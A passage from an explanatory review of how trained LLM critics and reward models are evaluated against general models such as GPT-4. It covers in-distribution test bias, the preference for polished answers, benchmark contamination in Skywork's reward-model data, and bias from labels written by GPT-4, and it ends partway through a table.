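Results in the same 2024 paper show how a test set can change the comparison with a larger model. On Auto-J's own test, with ties left out, Auto-J beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 26 points (76.64 to 50.64). On the human votes from MT-Bench, its lead was only 8 points (69.12 to 60.88). Against Mixtral, a newer general model, Auto-J won by 3 points on its own test and lost by 2 on MT-Bench. People labeled both tests, so a switch between human and machine labels does not explain the reversal.

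### The cost of an unfamiliar format

The prompt format explains much of Prometheus's low score of 24.58% on JudgeLM's test. Guessing would score about 50%, or 33% if a tie counts as a third outcome, which suggests that many of Prometheus's outputs contained no usable verdict. Huang and colleagues had put both answers in one prompt and asked for two grades, although Prometheus had learned to give only one. When they had it grade each answer separately and compared the grades, accuracy rose to 54.24%, which closed half of the 60-point gap to GPT-4 without any change to the model.

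The grading format may also explain some of the remaining gap. With only five possible grades, two answers often receive the same one. When Kim and colleagues used Prometheus to choose between answers, they sampled grades repeatedly until one answer scored higher.

On MT-Bench, Huang and colleagues had the critics judge multi-turn conversations, although all four had learned to judge single replies. GPT-4 was right 66.9% of the time, and the trained critics scored between 48.7% (JudgeLM) and 55.2% (PandaLM). Prometheus scored 53.2%, 13.7 points below GPT-4. In the original Prometheus paper, the gap on MT-Bench's human votes was only 6.2 points. Prometheus scored 57.72% and GPT-4 scored 63.87%, while guessing would score 34.26%. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and ran Prometheus differently, so the gap depends partly on how the experimenters adapted Prometheus.

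An in-distribution test favours the trained critic, but the general model has an advantage when the critic hasn't seen the format before. An experimenter can avoid both biases by keeping the format the critic learned and taking the questions and answers from a different source.

### Polished wrong answers

LLMBar is a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction better. It has one set of natural pairs and four adversarial sets, in which the wrong answer looks better on the surface, for example because it is longer or more fluent. Huang and colleagues report these accuracies:

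| Model | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | 62.0 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 46.8 | 28.3 |
| PandaLM, 7 billion | 59.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 42.6 | 26.1 |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | 70.0 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 46.8 | 23.9 |
| Prometheus, 7 billion | 53.0 | 22.4 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 62.0 | 26.9 | 42.4 | 55.3 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |

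Prometheus's scores are hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues used the prompt that asks for two grades at once. The other three critics, which used formats they had learned, did better than guessing on the natural pairs but chose the right answer only 16.5% to 28.3% of the time on three of the adversarial sets. Unreadable outputs would have lowered their scores on the natural pairs too, so a preference for polished answers more likely explains the low adversarial scores.

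An in-distribution test can easily hide a critic's preference for polished answers. If the better answers in the training data are usually the more polished ones, the same is true of a test set made by the same process, and a critic that rewards polish will score well on both. Checking whether an answer follows the instruction adds little to a general model's score on such a test.

It is less clear that critique training caused the preference, because Huang and colleagues did not test the critics' base models. They suggest that a model trained to write fluent text also prefers fluent text when it judges, and point to the better scores of DeBERTa, a small model that reads text but does not generate it. If so, the preference would come from the base model. However, GPT-4 also learned to write fluent text, and it scored 64% or more on every set. DeBERTa scored below 50% on three of the four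 adversarial sets. Huang and colleagues also write that they fine-tuned DeBERTa "on LLMBar". If that means it learned from LLMBar's pairs, it had an in-distribution advantage of its own.

### Critics that ignore their instructions

Huang and colleagues tested how well critics look for one particular fault chosen by the user, with benchmarks for factual errors (HaluEval, in three parts), toxic language (ToxicChat) and safety (SALAD-Bench). They ran Auto-J and Prometheus once with a prompt that named the fault and once with the critic's ordinary prompt. On the HaluEval and ToxicChat tests, naming the fault changed Auto-J's accuracy by at most 1.4 points and lowered Prometheus's by 1 to 4 points. GPT-4 beat both critics on every test they were run on, often by more than 10 points.

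Huang and colleagues conclude from this that both critics had lost their general ability to understand instructions. But their own results contradict this for Auto-J, whose accuracy on SALAD-Bench rose from 71.77% to 86.88% when the prompt asked for the safer answer. They also give no results for GPT-4 without the specific prompt, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a general model gains from one.

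Huang and colleagues found better evidence that JudgeLM and PandaLM had become rigid. They prompted both critics to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, but both kept to the output order from their training, and their accuracy changed by less than one point. The same instruction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.7 points on JudgeLM's test set and 5.6 points on PandaLM's.

Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy by 13.8 points on its own test and 27.0 points on PandaLM's. It also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test by 10.9 points, so trained critics are not the only models that do worse with examples.

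### A classifier that cannot write a critique

To find out what the critics had learned, Huang and colleagues trained three new models on each critic's training data. The first was a Vicuna-7B that wrote its judgement as text, as the original critics do. The second was a Vicuna-7B with a new output layer that gave only a class or a number. The third was DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of Vicuna's size and also gave a class or a number.

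| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original critic | 82.39 | 68.97 | 53.6 | 0.864 |
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.44 | 72.37 | 47.6 | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, class or number only | 82.16 | 70.87 | 46.8 | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, class or number only | 81.30 | 72.27 | 31.7 | 0.835 |
| GPT-4 | 84.24 | 75.78 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

DeBERTa nearly matched or beat the original critics on three of the four tests. It failed on Auto-J's test, possibly because its input is limited to 512 tokens and many items are longer. On PandaLM's test, its accuracy was high but its F1 was 9 points lower than PandaLM's, so it probably did worse than PandaLM on the less common outcomes.

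On Prometheus's test, DeBERTa beat GPT-4 by 0.835 to 0.742. Few people would conclude that DeBERTa, which is much smaller than Prometheus and cannot write criticism, judges answers better than GPT-4. Yet training on the same data gave it most of Prometheus's 0.122 lead over GPT-4, so that lead is poor evidence that critique training can replace scale.

The models trained on the same data also agreed closely with each other. On Prometheus's test, their correlations with one another were 0.954 to 0.977, compared with 0.623 to 0.630 for their correlations with GPT-4. Some of this agreement is to be expected because all three are close to the answer key. If the errors of two models were independent, their correlation with each other would be roughly the product of their correlations with the key. For the two Vicuna models, that is

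0.826 × 0.846 = 0.70

but the actual figure is 0.961, so they make many of the same errors. For DeBERTa and GPT-4, the product is 0.835 × 0.742 = 0.62, almost exactly the observed 0.623, which suggests that their errors are unrelated. DeBERTa has a different architecture from Vicuna and a different starting point, which makes the shared training data the likeliest source of the common errors. JudgeLM's test gave a similar pattern, with an F1 of about 83 to 85 when Huang and colleagues scored one trained model's verdicts against another's, and about 65 against GPT-4's.

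### Did training narrow the critics?

Huang and colleagues conclude that each critic has "degenerated into a task-specific classifier" that overfits its training data. The DeBERTa experiment shows that a classifier is enough to do well on most of the critics' own tests. It does not show that the critics can do nothing else, and a claim that they lost an ability needs a comparison with the same models before training. Kim and colleagues made that comparison for Prometheus:

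| Test set | Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | Llama 2 chat, 70 billion | Prometheus, 13 billion | Prometheus's lead over the 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, familiar rubrics | 0.441 | 0.572 | 0.861 | 0.289 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.211 | 0.376 | 0.466 | 0.090 |
| MT-Bench | −0.020 | 0.226 | 0.473 | 0.247 |
| FLASK | 0.265 | 0.336 | 0.467 | 0.131 |

The last three sets contain ordinary chatbots' answers to questions written by other people. GPT-4's grades serve as the answer key, and every model received a reference answer. Prometheus did better than its base model on all three, so its training gave it some skill that transfers to new material in the same format. It also improved at choosing between two answers on MT-Bench, from 52.34% to 57.72%, although it had never trained on pairs of answers.

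The in-distribution test still exaggerates what training achieved relative to size. Prometheus's lead in correlation over the 70-billion-parameter model falls from 0.289 on Feedback Bench to an average of 0.156 on the other sets, a little over half as much. The fall in Prometheus's own correlation, from 0.861 to about 0.47, would be a misleading measure of this exaggeration because the untrained model's correlation falls too. Feedback Bench spreads its answers evenly over the five grades, which probably makes a high correlation easier for any model to reach.

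Some of the narrowness that Huang and colleagues found is specific to critics trained on one format. Auto-J, which was trained on two formats, stayed within 6.5 points of GPT-4 on all three pairwise tests and came close to GPT-3.5 on Prometheus's test. It also had nearly twice as many parameters as JudgeLM and PandaLM, so the second format may not fully explain its broader performance.

Prometheus 2 was a more direct attempt to fix the problem in 2024. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of a general model to grade single answers and another copy to choose between two, then merged them. In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of each parameter:

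merged = α × grading copy + (1 − α) × choosing copy

They used a variant of this and report that it worked better than training one model on both formats together. The critic built from Mistral 7B scored 75.07% on Auto-J's test without ties, compared with 60.94% for the original Mistral model and 76.64% for Auto-J itself. On MT-Bench, the critic scored higher than the original model without ties (70.78% compared with 63.82%) but lower when ties counted (50.45% compared with 53.81%).

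Training on both formats did not remove the advantage of a test set made like the training data. The larger version of Prometheus 2, built from Mixtral, beat GPT-4 by 0.898 to 0.753 on Feedback Bench but lost by 0.679 to 0.555 on FLASK, where the reference grades came from people. Training Mixtral as a critic raised its score by 0.225 on Feedback Bench and by 0.135 on FLASK, where it started at 0.420. The two test sets also differ in who produced the labels, which could explain part of the difference in results.

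### Out-of-domain tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer critics, like the J1 judges, are often trained with reinforcement learning. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics this way on three maths datasets, rewarding both useful critiques and correct verdicts. They tested the critics on two other datasets, SVAMP and TheoremQA, and measured how often a second model solved the problems after reading the critique.

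With critic and solver both based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP and from 19.4% to 21.4% on TheoremQA. The average gain on these two datasets was 5.7 points, compared with 9.0 on new problems from the three training datasets. For the 3-billion version, the corresponding averages were about 4.7 and 9.4 points. The critic's skill carried over, but with a smaller effect, and only to other maths problems with checkable answers. Gains also varied widely between datasets. With the 7-billion critic, accuracy on AQuA, one of the training datasets, rose by only 2.4 points, far less than on SVAMP.

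Critics trained to imitate written critiques transferred less well. Under the same conditions, the 7-billion-parameter version of such a critic raised accuracy to 83.0% on SVAMP and 20.5% on TheoremQA. Xi and colleagues report no out-of-domain results for a larger general model as a critic, so their results show that training can generalise, but not that it can substitute for a larger model.

The effect of the training data is easiest to see in two critics from *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), both trained from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Both check whether a model has copied the wrong value from a table or left out a row it needs. Critic-4B was trained on real answers that Qwen3-8B had given to questions from a single dataset, WTQ. Critic-4B-Synthetic was trained on errors that Yang and colleagues created by rule. They swapped a value with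 one from another row or column, deleted a row from the table, or removed an item from a list in the answer.

The test set for Critic-4B and the untrained model contained answers from three models to questions from three datasets, with 400 passages for each of the nine combinations. Only one combination matched Critic-4B's training data in both model and dataset. Critic-4B beat the untrained model on all nine, with an overall F1 of 78.16 compared with 69.51. Half the passages contained errors, so flagging every passage would give an F1 of 66.7, only slightly below the untrained model's score.

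The critic trained on artificial errors gained most when the answers came from the same model as its training data or the questions came from the same dataset. Its performance declined on FinQA, which uses financial tables, and on answers from Llama 4 Scout, which does not reason at length. If Yang and colleagues had tested it only on Qwen3-8B's answers to WTQ questions, it would have looked like a success. They suspect that it learned the quirks of the artificial errors.

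Critic-4B was trained on one model's answers to one dataset, but it also improved on financial tables and on the answers of models with a different style. This suggests that a trained critic can be more than a classifier for its own dataset. However, its task was the same narrow one throughout, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled both its training data and its test data. The comparison of critics also did not include a larger general model without access to the correct answer, so it does not test whether training can replace scale.

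### The user with a fixed task

A user who always has the same task can argue that in-distribution skill is what they need. A company that only grades replies to its own customers has little reason to care how the critic does on olympiad maths. The Prometheus paper has some evidence for this view. Kim and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the 12 broad rubrics that FLASK uses. This critic had a correlation of 0.517 on FLASK, ahead of Prometheus (0.467), GPT-3.5 (0.422) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 (0.336), but it did worse than Prometheus on Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench.

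The reply is sound as long as the test items come from the user's own task. Feedback Bench resembles Prometheus's training data, but it doesn't resemble the task of a company whose customers don't write like GPT-4. The reply also supports critique training less than it may seem to. If the user only wants a verdict on a fixed task, a small classifier like DeBERTa may do nearly as well for a fraction of the cost. The case for a larger trained critic then depends on needing the written explanation, or on having items too long for the small model to read.

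Even when the task is fixed, the answers under review can change without the user noticing, because developers keep replacing the models that produce them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured the effect by changing the source of the answers while keeping the type of question the same. The answers to olympiad-style maths problems came from an older, weaker group of models, which were correct 17% to 26% of the time, and a newer, stronger group, which were correct 42% to 50% of the time. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

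All the critics trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Critics trained on the stronger models' answers did better on the same test, so the mismatch between training and test answers probably contributed to the drop, though the stronger answers may also be harder to judge. Critics trained on the stronger answers judged the weaker ones about as well as critics trained on the weaker answers did, and sometimes better. Stronger answers may therefore be better training material in general, which would account for some of the benefit of retraining. Either way, a user who upgrades a chatbot should expect to retest its critic and perhaps retrain it.

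Huang and colleagues propose a practical compromise that they call CascadedEval. The trained critic judges every item, and the half about which it is least confident goes to GPT-4. Their measure of confidence is based on entropy. For each token of the output, they compute

−Σ p log p

over all the tokens the critic could have chosen, where p is the probability it gave to each, and then take the average over the output. The result is close to zero when the critic puts almost all the probability on one choice at each step. They also subtract the entropy of the untrained base model, in order to isolate the confidence that comes from critique training.

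The table gives the average score over SALAD-Bench and the test sets of JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| JudgeLM alone | 69.68 |
| JudgeLM, with half the items going to GPT-4 | 77.51 |
| Auto-J alone | 69.08 |
| Auto-J, with half the items going to GPT-4 | 77.22 |
| GPT-4 alone | 78.92 |

The combined systems sent half the items to GPT-4 and closed about 85% of the gap to it. Sending a random half would have closed 50% of the gap and given averages of about 74, so choosing the half by confidence added roughly 3 points. On JudgeLM's own test, the combination of JudgeLM and GPT-4 scored 84.53%, slightly above the 84.24% for GPT-4 alone.

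The scheme lets a user keep the trained critic for familiar cases, but it works only if low confidence reliably marks the unfamiliar ones. SALAD-Bench was far from Auto-J's training data. The scheme would have accepted, without further checking, the half of the verdicts about which Auto-J was most confident, and 82% of those were right. GPT-4 was right on nearly 99% of the whole set.

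## Test items that appear in the training data

A critic may be able to recall a test item that was in its training data instead of judging it, whereas it still has to judge a new item from a familiar source. How much this leakage helps depends on whether only the prompt of a pairwise item leaked, or also the two answers and the label.

If only the prompt leaked, the training data contains the same prompt with different answers. When the prompt is a maths problem, the critic may have learned that the result is 42 and can look for it in the two test answers, even though it has never seen them. For an open question, such as a request for a poem, it can learn only what kind of answer the training labels favoured. Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuned critics did worse on questions absent from their training data, so even a leaked prompt can improve a critic's score.

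If the prompt and both answers appear in the training data without the label, the critic may recognise the answers. This helps when the correct answer is a widely copied textbook solution and the wrong one was written for the benchmark, because the critic can pick the familiar one. If both answers are equally familiar, recognising them helps little.

If the label also leaked into the training data, the critic can memorize the verdict. It could then score 100% without being able to find any errors in new answers.

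Critics are trained on labelled answers, so their training data is more likely than a general model's to include a test item's label. General models are trained on web text, which is more likely to include the item's prompt or a published solution. That text may also include labels if the developers collected it from sites where researchers publish benchmarks.

### Skywork's training data and RewardBench

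The best-documented leak involves two reward models that Skywork AI trained on about 82,000 preference pairs, described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench with a score of 93.8. GPT-4o scored 86.7, so the trained critic appeared to clearly outperform a large general model.

A third of the pairs came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The Magpie method gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model generates something a user might ask and then answers it. An older reward model, ArmoRM, then scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the better and worse answers of a pair.

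Many prompts made this way matched a benchmark, though they should not have. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert, who had helped create RewardBench, reported 673 matches between Skywork's data and the benchmark's 2,985 prompts.

| Part of RewardBench | Matches |
|---|---|
| Maths (the subset math-prm) | 233 |
| Code, in six programming languages | 44 to 53 per language, 297 in total |
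| Requests that a model should refuse | 65 |
| LLMBar | 36 |
| AlpacaEval | 32 |
| MT-Bench | 10 |

The six code subsets pose the same problems in different languages, so the similar counts probably come from the same 50 or so problems.

### What the n-gram check detects

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. Lambert's script lists every run of 7 to 13 words in each prompt and reports a match if two prompts share at least one. It also gives each match a score, the number of shared runs. If two prompts share one unbroken passage of n words (at least 12, with no run repeated), the score is

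Σ (n − k + 1) for k = 7 to 13, which equals 7n − 63

The three matches that Lambert prints have scores of 2,128, 350 and 294. These scores are consistent with shared passages of 313, 59 and 51 words, which are so long that they must be copies. One match is a guessing game about the user's personality, and another is a prompt for the model to act as an advertising keyword generator.

A shared run of only seven words scores 1 and counts as a match, so two different maths problems that both begin "What is the sum of all positive integers" would match. Maths and code prompts, which are full of stock phrases like this, account for 79% of the matches, so the number of true copies could be well below 673. With its default settings, the script's word counter also skips punctuation and one-character words, so problems that differ only in single digits can look identical. The published script also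 counts a RewardBench prompt once for each part of Skywork's data that it matches, so the same prompt can be counted more than once.

The check also misses some leaks. A language model can easily reword a prompt so that no seven-word run remains, and shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question can also prevent a match. The script compares only prompts, so it can't detect leaked answers or labels. In the Magpie data, the answers came from Llama and the labels from ArmoRM, so Lambert documented a leak of prompts alone.

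### Scores before and after cleaning

Lambert published a version of the dataset without any matching pairs, and the RewardBench leaderboard gained a flag for models known to have trained on the original. Skywork made its own cleaned version by removing matching pairs only from Magpie Ultra. This cut the number of flagged training prompts from 5,402 to 445, but RewardBench matches fell only from 673 to 460 because other parts of the data also contained matches.

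Liu and colleagues then retrained both models on the cleaned data. The RewardBench 2 scores come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench, reasoning section | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, original data | 92.5 | 96.2 | 73.1 |
| 8 billion, cleaned data | 93.1 | 96.7 | 71.8 |
| 27 billion, original data | 93.8 | 96.1 | 75.8 |
| 27 billion, cleaned data | 94.3 | 98.1 | 75.3 |

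Cleaning the training data raised the RewardBench scores. If the leaked prompts had inflated those scores, cleaning should have lowered them, most of all in the reasoning section, which contains the maths and code items. On RewardBench 2, which has mostly new prompts, the cleaned models did slightly worse, which is also the opposite of what inflation would produce. Skywork also tried removing every matching pair, and the results stayed almost the same.

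Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. They mention using a validation set to stop training early only for the retrained models, which weakens the comparison, and single training runs also vary a little by chance. Still, the experiment is good evidence that this leak explains little or none of the 7-point lead over GPT-4o.

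Other critics were exposed in the same way. The same script found 800 matches in Preference 700K and 381 in Nectar, two datasets that developers often use to train reward models. According to the V2 paper, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built on Skywork's models or on very similar data.

A developer can also fit a benchmark without training on any of its items, by trying many selections of data and keeping the one that scores best. After the release, Skywork filtered its data further and reached 96.8 with the 27-billion-parameter model. The 2024 paper says it is unclear whether scores like these reflect overfitting or a better reward model, which an n-gram check cannot determine.

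### Exposure of general models

Lambert thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama on some of the RewardBench prompts, though he wanted more evidence on where each came from. Llama could hardly have produced a 313-word copy from an almost empty input otherwise. Meta could have trained on the prompts without using RewardBench itself, because the benchmark took them from older collections. Lambert notes that some of the LLMBar prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca, so any developer who used the same public data could have trained a general model on them.

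This exposure can favour either side. Large models tend to memorise more of their training text than small ones, so a large general model may have memorised solutions that a small trained critic has to work out, which makes the general model look like a better critic than it is. But a trained critic inherits the exposure of its base model. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter critic started from Llama 3.1, so it may have been trained on the same prompts twice, first by Meta and then by Skywork. It would then have an unfair advantage over a general model whose developers had filtered out the benchmark. The exposure partly cancels out if both models come from the same family.

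The V2 paper allows a rough test of whether Llama-based critics gain from contamination. Liu and colleagues trained several base models on the same new data, 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the critic from Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.8 and the one from Qwen 3 8B scored 79.3, although Qwen 3 is about a year newer. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) suggests this gap may be a sign that some contamination came through the base model. However, Google's Gemma 2 9B, which is also older than Qwen 3, scored 82.8 with the same data, so some base models may simply make better reward models.

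### Removing an instruction from JudgeBench

Wang had a more direct reason to suspect Skywork's new critics. The best of them, an experimental 8-billion-parameter model, was also trained on pairs that the selection had rejected, with their labels reversed. It came first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks, and Skywork had not released the model's training data. Wang measured its score on JudgeBench at 82%, slightly above the 80.9% that the leaderboard lists for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. The reward model uses about as much computation as generating one token, while o3-mini generates thousands of tokens before giving a verdict.

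Wang's test uses the 154 knowledge items in JudgeBench. Their prompts end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen option five times, as in "KKKKK". The answers also state the letter once on its own, so the repetition isn't needed to tell which answer is right. Wang deleted the instruction and the five-letter strings, then ran five Skywork critics on the original and edited versions.

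| Critic | Original items | Edited items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, experimental | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen 3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024 version, original data | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 version, cleaned data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The experimental model went from 124 correct items to 103. The standard error of an accuracy p on 154 items is

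√(p(1 − p) / 154)

or 3.2 points for the higher score and 3.8 for the lower. If the two results were independent, the 95% margin for their difference would be about ±10 points, so a drop of 13.6 is unlikely to be chance. Using the same items twice usually makes the margin smaller.

It is less certain that this model fell by more than the others. Its closest relative, the ordinary V2 model from Llama 3.1, lost 4.6 points, 9.0 fewer than this model. The margin of error for that difference depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction, which Wang does not report. If the edit only turned right verdicts into wrong ones, the margin is roughly ±6 points and the difference is probably real. If the verdicts on the two versions were as unrelated as those on two separate tests, the margin is about ±14 points and the difference could be due to chance.

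A real excess would still not prove that JudgeBench items were in the training data. All five models lost accuracy, including the 2024 model trained on the original data, which came out in September 2024, before JudgeBench, so the edit itself seems to make the items harder. A reward model computes its score from its internal state at the last token. The five-letter string is usually near the end of the answer, so removing it changes the text just before the model produces its score. The experimental model may have learned from other data to rely on such endings.

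Skywork's description of its filter is also evidence against simple copying. The V2 paper reports that Skywork removed every training pair whose prompt shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. The instruction to repeat the letter is 15 words long, so this filter should have removed any training prompt that contained it word for word, though a reworded version could have passed. Skywork later checked runs of 5 to 13 words in both prompts and answers, used a large language model to screen out accidental matches, and reported no real leaks. About 23% of the items flagged in the original 13-word check had been false alarms.

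Wang concludes only that the model may have been trained on benchmark data. Wang is the first author of the papers on HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's reward models competed with Skywork's for first place on RewardBench. Wang names no employer in the post. Anyone can repeat the test, because the models and the JudgeBench items are public. Skywork does not appear to have replied directly to the post, although its extended check of prompts and answers is relevant to the same suspicion.

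Whatever caused the drop, the test matters for comparisons with general models. The knowledge items make up 44% of JudgeBench, so using the edited result would lower the experimental model's overall score from 82% to about 76%, below o3-mini's 80.9%. Wang did not run o3-mini on the edited items, and o3-mini's score might fall too. Even so, a lead that depends on five repeated letters is weak evidence that a small critic can replace a large reasoning model.

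### Critics that write critiques

These cases all concern reward models, but Skywork also made critics that write out a judgement. The 70-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic ranks sixth, with a score of 93.3, on Skywork's October 2024 list of RewardBench rankings. Skywork released it at about the same time as the reward models and probably trained it on some of the same preference pairs, along with errors that Skywork inserted into good answers.

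Skywork says in its description of the critic that the training data contains no test information from RewardBench. The description gives rankings as of September 2024, before the company reported the Magpie overlap in its reward-model data. This timing makes the claim less convincing, but it does not show that the critic benefited from leaked test items. There seems to be no documented case of such leakage raising the score of a critic that writes text, and no before-and-after comparison for Skywork-Critic like the one for the reward models.

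A critic could benefit from having seen test items in training. If it remembers a problem's result, it can write a convincing explanation of why an answer is wrong without having found the mistake. The closest known case is the J1 judge, whose training data and test drew on the same maths dataset, but this does not prove that they shared items.

### New prompts in RewardBench 2

To prevent leakage, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from unreleased chatbot conversations, mostly from the WildChat collection. They built the safety prompts on an existing dataset and wrote their own questions for the category where many answers are right. They also compared the prompts with twenty common benchmarks and made sure none overlapped.

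Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The V2 paper gives scores on both for trained critics and general models:

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | 93.8 | 75.8 | 18.0 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 95.1 | 76.5 | 18.6 |
| InternLM2 reward model, 20 billion | 90.2 | 56.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 21.8 |
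| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 64.7 | 19.5 |

The new benchmark has harder items, and guessing alone scores 25 points less on it, so the fall in scores does not measure the amount of leakage. The general models' scores also fell about as far as those of most of the trained critics. Skywork's lead over GPT-4o grew from 7.1 to 10.9 points, so it did not depend on familiar prompts.

Familiarity with how the test items are constructed may still have helped. RewardBench 2 has a section called Focus, in which the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt. It uses the same method as LLMBar, which was part of the first benchmark. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, Skywork's data was particularly useful for Focus and safety. On four of the five other benchmarks in the V2 paper, GPT-4o beats the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model by 4.3 to 7.4 points.

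Malik and colleagues also found that scores on their two benchmarks correlated less closely for other developers' models than for their own. They take this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench. InternLM2's 34-point drop would fit that explanation, but it could equally reflect a weakness in the skills the new benchmark added.

RewardBench 2 also provides the best evidence that leakage alone does not explain Skywork's V2 results. It came out in June 2025, after Skywork had run its main experiments on data selection and about a month before the V2 models were released. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1 and the experimental one 86.5, compared with 77.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best general model Malik and colleagues had tested. Copying older benchmarks would not give a trained critic a lead of 7 to 9 points on new prompts. But the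 items have been public since the release, so a high score from a model trained after June 2025 is weaker evidence against leakage.

### Private and changing test sets

A private test set would stay useful longer because developers could not train on it or use it to select their data. Wang recommends one for reward models, citing Scale AI's closed leaderboards. Wang also objects that RewardBench's flag penalizes openness, since developers can avoid it by hiding their training data. Wang proposes labeling every model by whether its developer has released the data, only the weights, or neither.

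On Skywork's private test of human preferences, the ordinary V2 model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its lead of 6.9 points over GPT-4o is less than half its average lead of 15.4 points on the seven public benchmarks. Leakage is not necessarily the reason for the difference, because disagreement between people may compress all the scores on such a test. The private test may still favour Skywork's critic, since the company's own annotators may have labelled both the test and some of the training data.

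An independent organisation could avoid that problem, but keeping the items secret is harder when testing general models than when testing trained critics. The organisation can run a downloadable critic on its own computers, but testing a commercial general model means sending the items to the company that trains it. If the company kept them for later training, its next model would have the advantage. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test's labels.

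*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) proposes choosing new test pairs from a large pool of prompts for each evaluation. Developers may know the pool but not which pairs will be chosen, so memorising a fixed set of verdicts no longer works. However, someone has to label the new pairs each time.

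## Labels and reference critiques written by GPT-4

A test set with no leaked items can still favour a trained critic if the same model labelled both the training data and the test set. In 2023, that model was often GPT-4. The score then measures how often the critic agrees with GPT-4, so copying one of GPT-4's mistakes raises the score as much as copying a correct judgement.

GPT-4 wrote the judgements in both JudgeLM's training data and its benchmark. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that the critic agrees with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, which "even surpasses human-to-human agreement".

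### A less accurate critic with a higher score

Suppose a test asks for a verdict of right or wrong on each item. The teacher's verdicts serve as the answer key, and 85% of them are correct. A general model is correct on 90% of the items, and its errors are independent of the teacher's. The two agree when both are correct or both are mistaken:

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78

A trained student gives the teacher's verdict on a random 90% of the items and the opposite verdict on the others. It is correct when it copies a correct verdict or reverses a mistaken one:

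0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

| Critic | Score (agreement with the teacher) | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained student | 90% | 78% |
| General model | 78% | 90% |
| Perfect critic | 85% | 100% |

The benchmark scores the student 12 points above the general model, although the student is 12 points less accurate. It would also score the student above a perfect critic.

The distortion depends on how often the teacher is correct. If the teacher were correct 99% of the time, the general model would score 89.2% and the student would be correct on 89.2% of items, so the score would be nearly fair.

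The student's accuracy also depends on where it disagrees with the teacher. If it disagreed only where the teacher was wrong, it would be correct on 95% of the items. If it disagreed only where the teacher was right, it would be correct on 75%. Its score is 90% in both cases. The first case is more likely when the teacher's mistakes are random, because a student cannot learn to predict random mistakes but can easily learn a systematic one, such as a preference for long answers.

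The example assumes two possible verdicts, so two critics that are both wrong always agree. If they can also call a tie, their wrong verdicts may differ, and the general model's score could fall to 76.5%.

The general model scores higher if it shares the teacher's errors. If both are wrong on x items per 100, they agree on 75 + 2x. With independent errors, x = 1.5 and the general model scores 78%. If the teacher also makes all ten of the general model's errors, the general model scores 95% and beats the student. The general model and the student tie at x = 7.5, when the teacher shares three quarters of the general model's errors. GPT-4 labels therefore favour a critic trained by GPT-4 over an unrelated general model, but they can also favour general models that resemble GPT-4, and most of all GPT-4 itself.

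The same arithmetic shows why JudgeLM's comparison with people is misleading. Two people who are each correct 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on only 82% of items. They would still be more accurate than the student, which agrees with its teacher on 90% of them.

### The origin of the labels in the critics' own tests

Huang and colleagues list who labelled the data for the four critics they studied. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their results, show how far ahead of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each critic was on its own test.

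| Critic | Training labels | Test labels | Lead over GPT-3.5 | Lead over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
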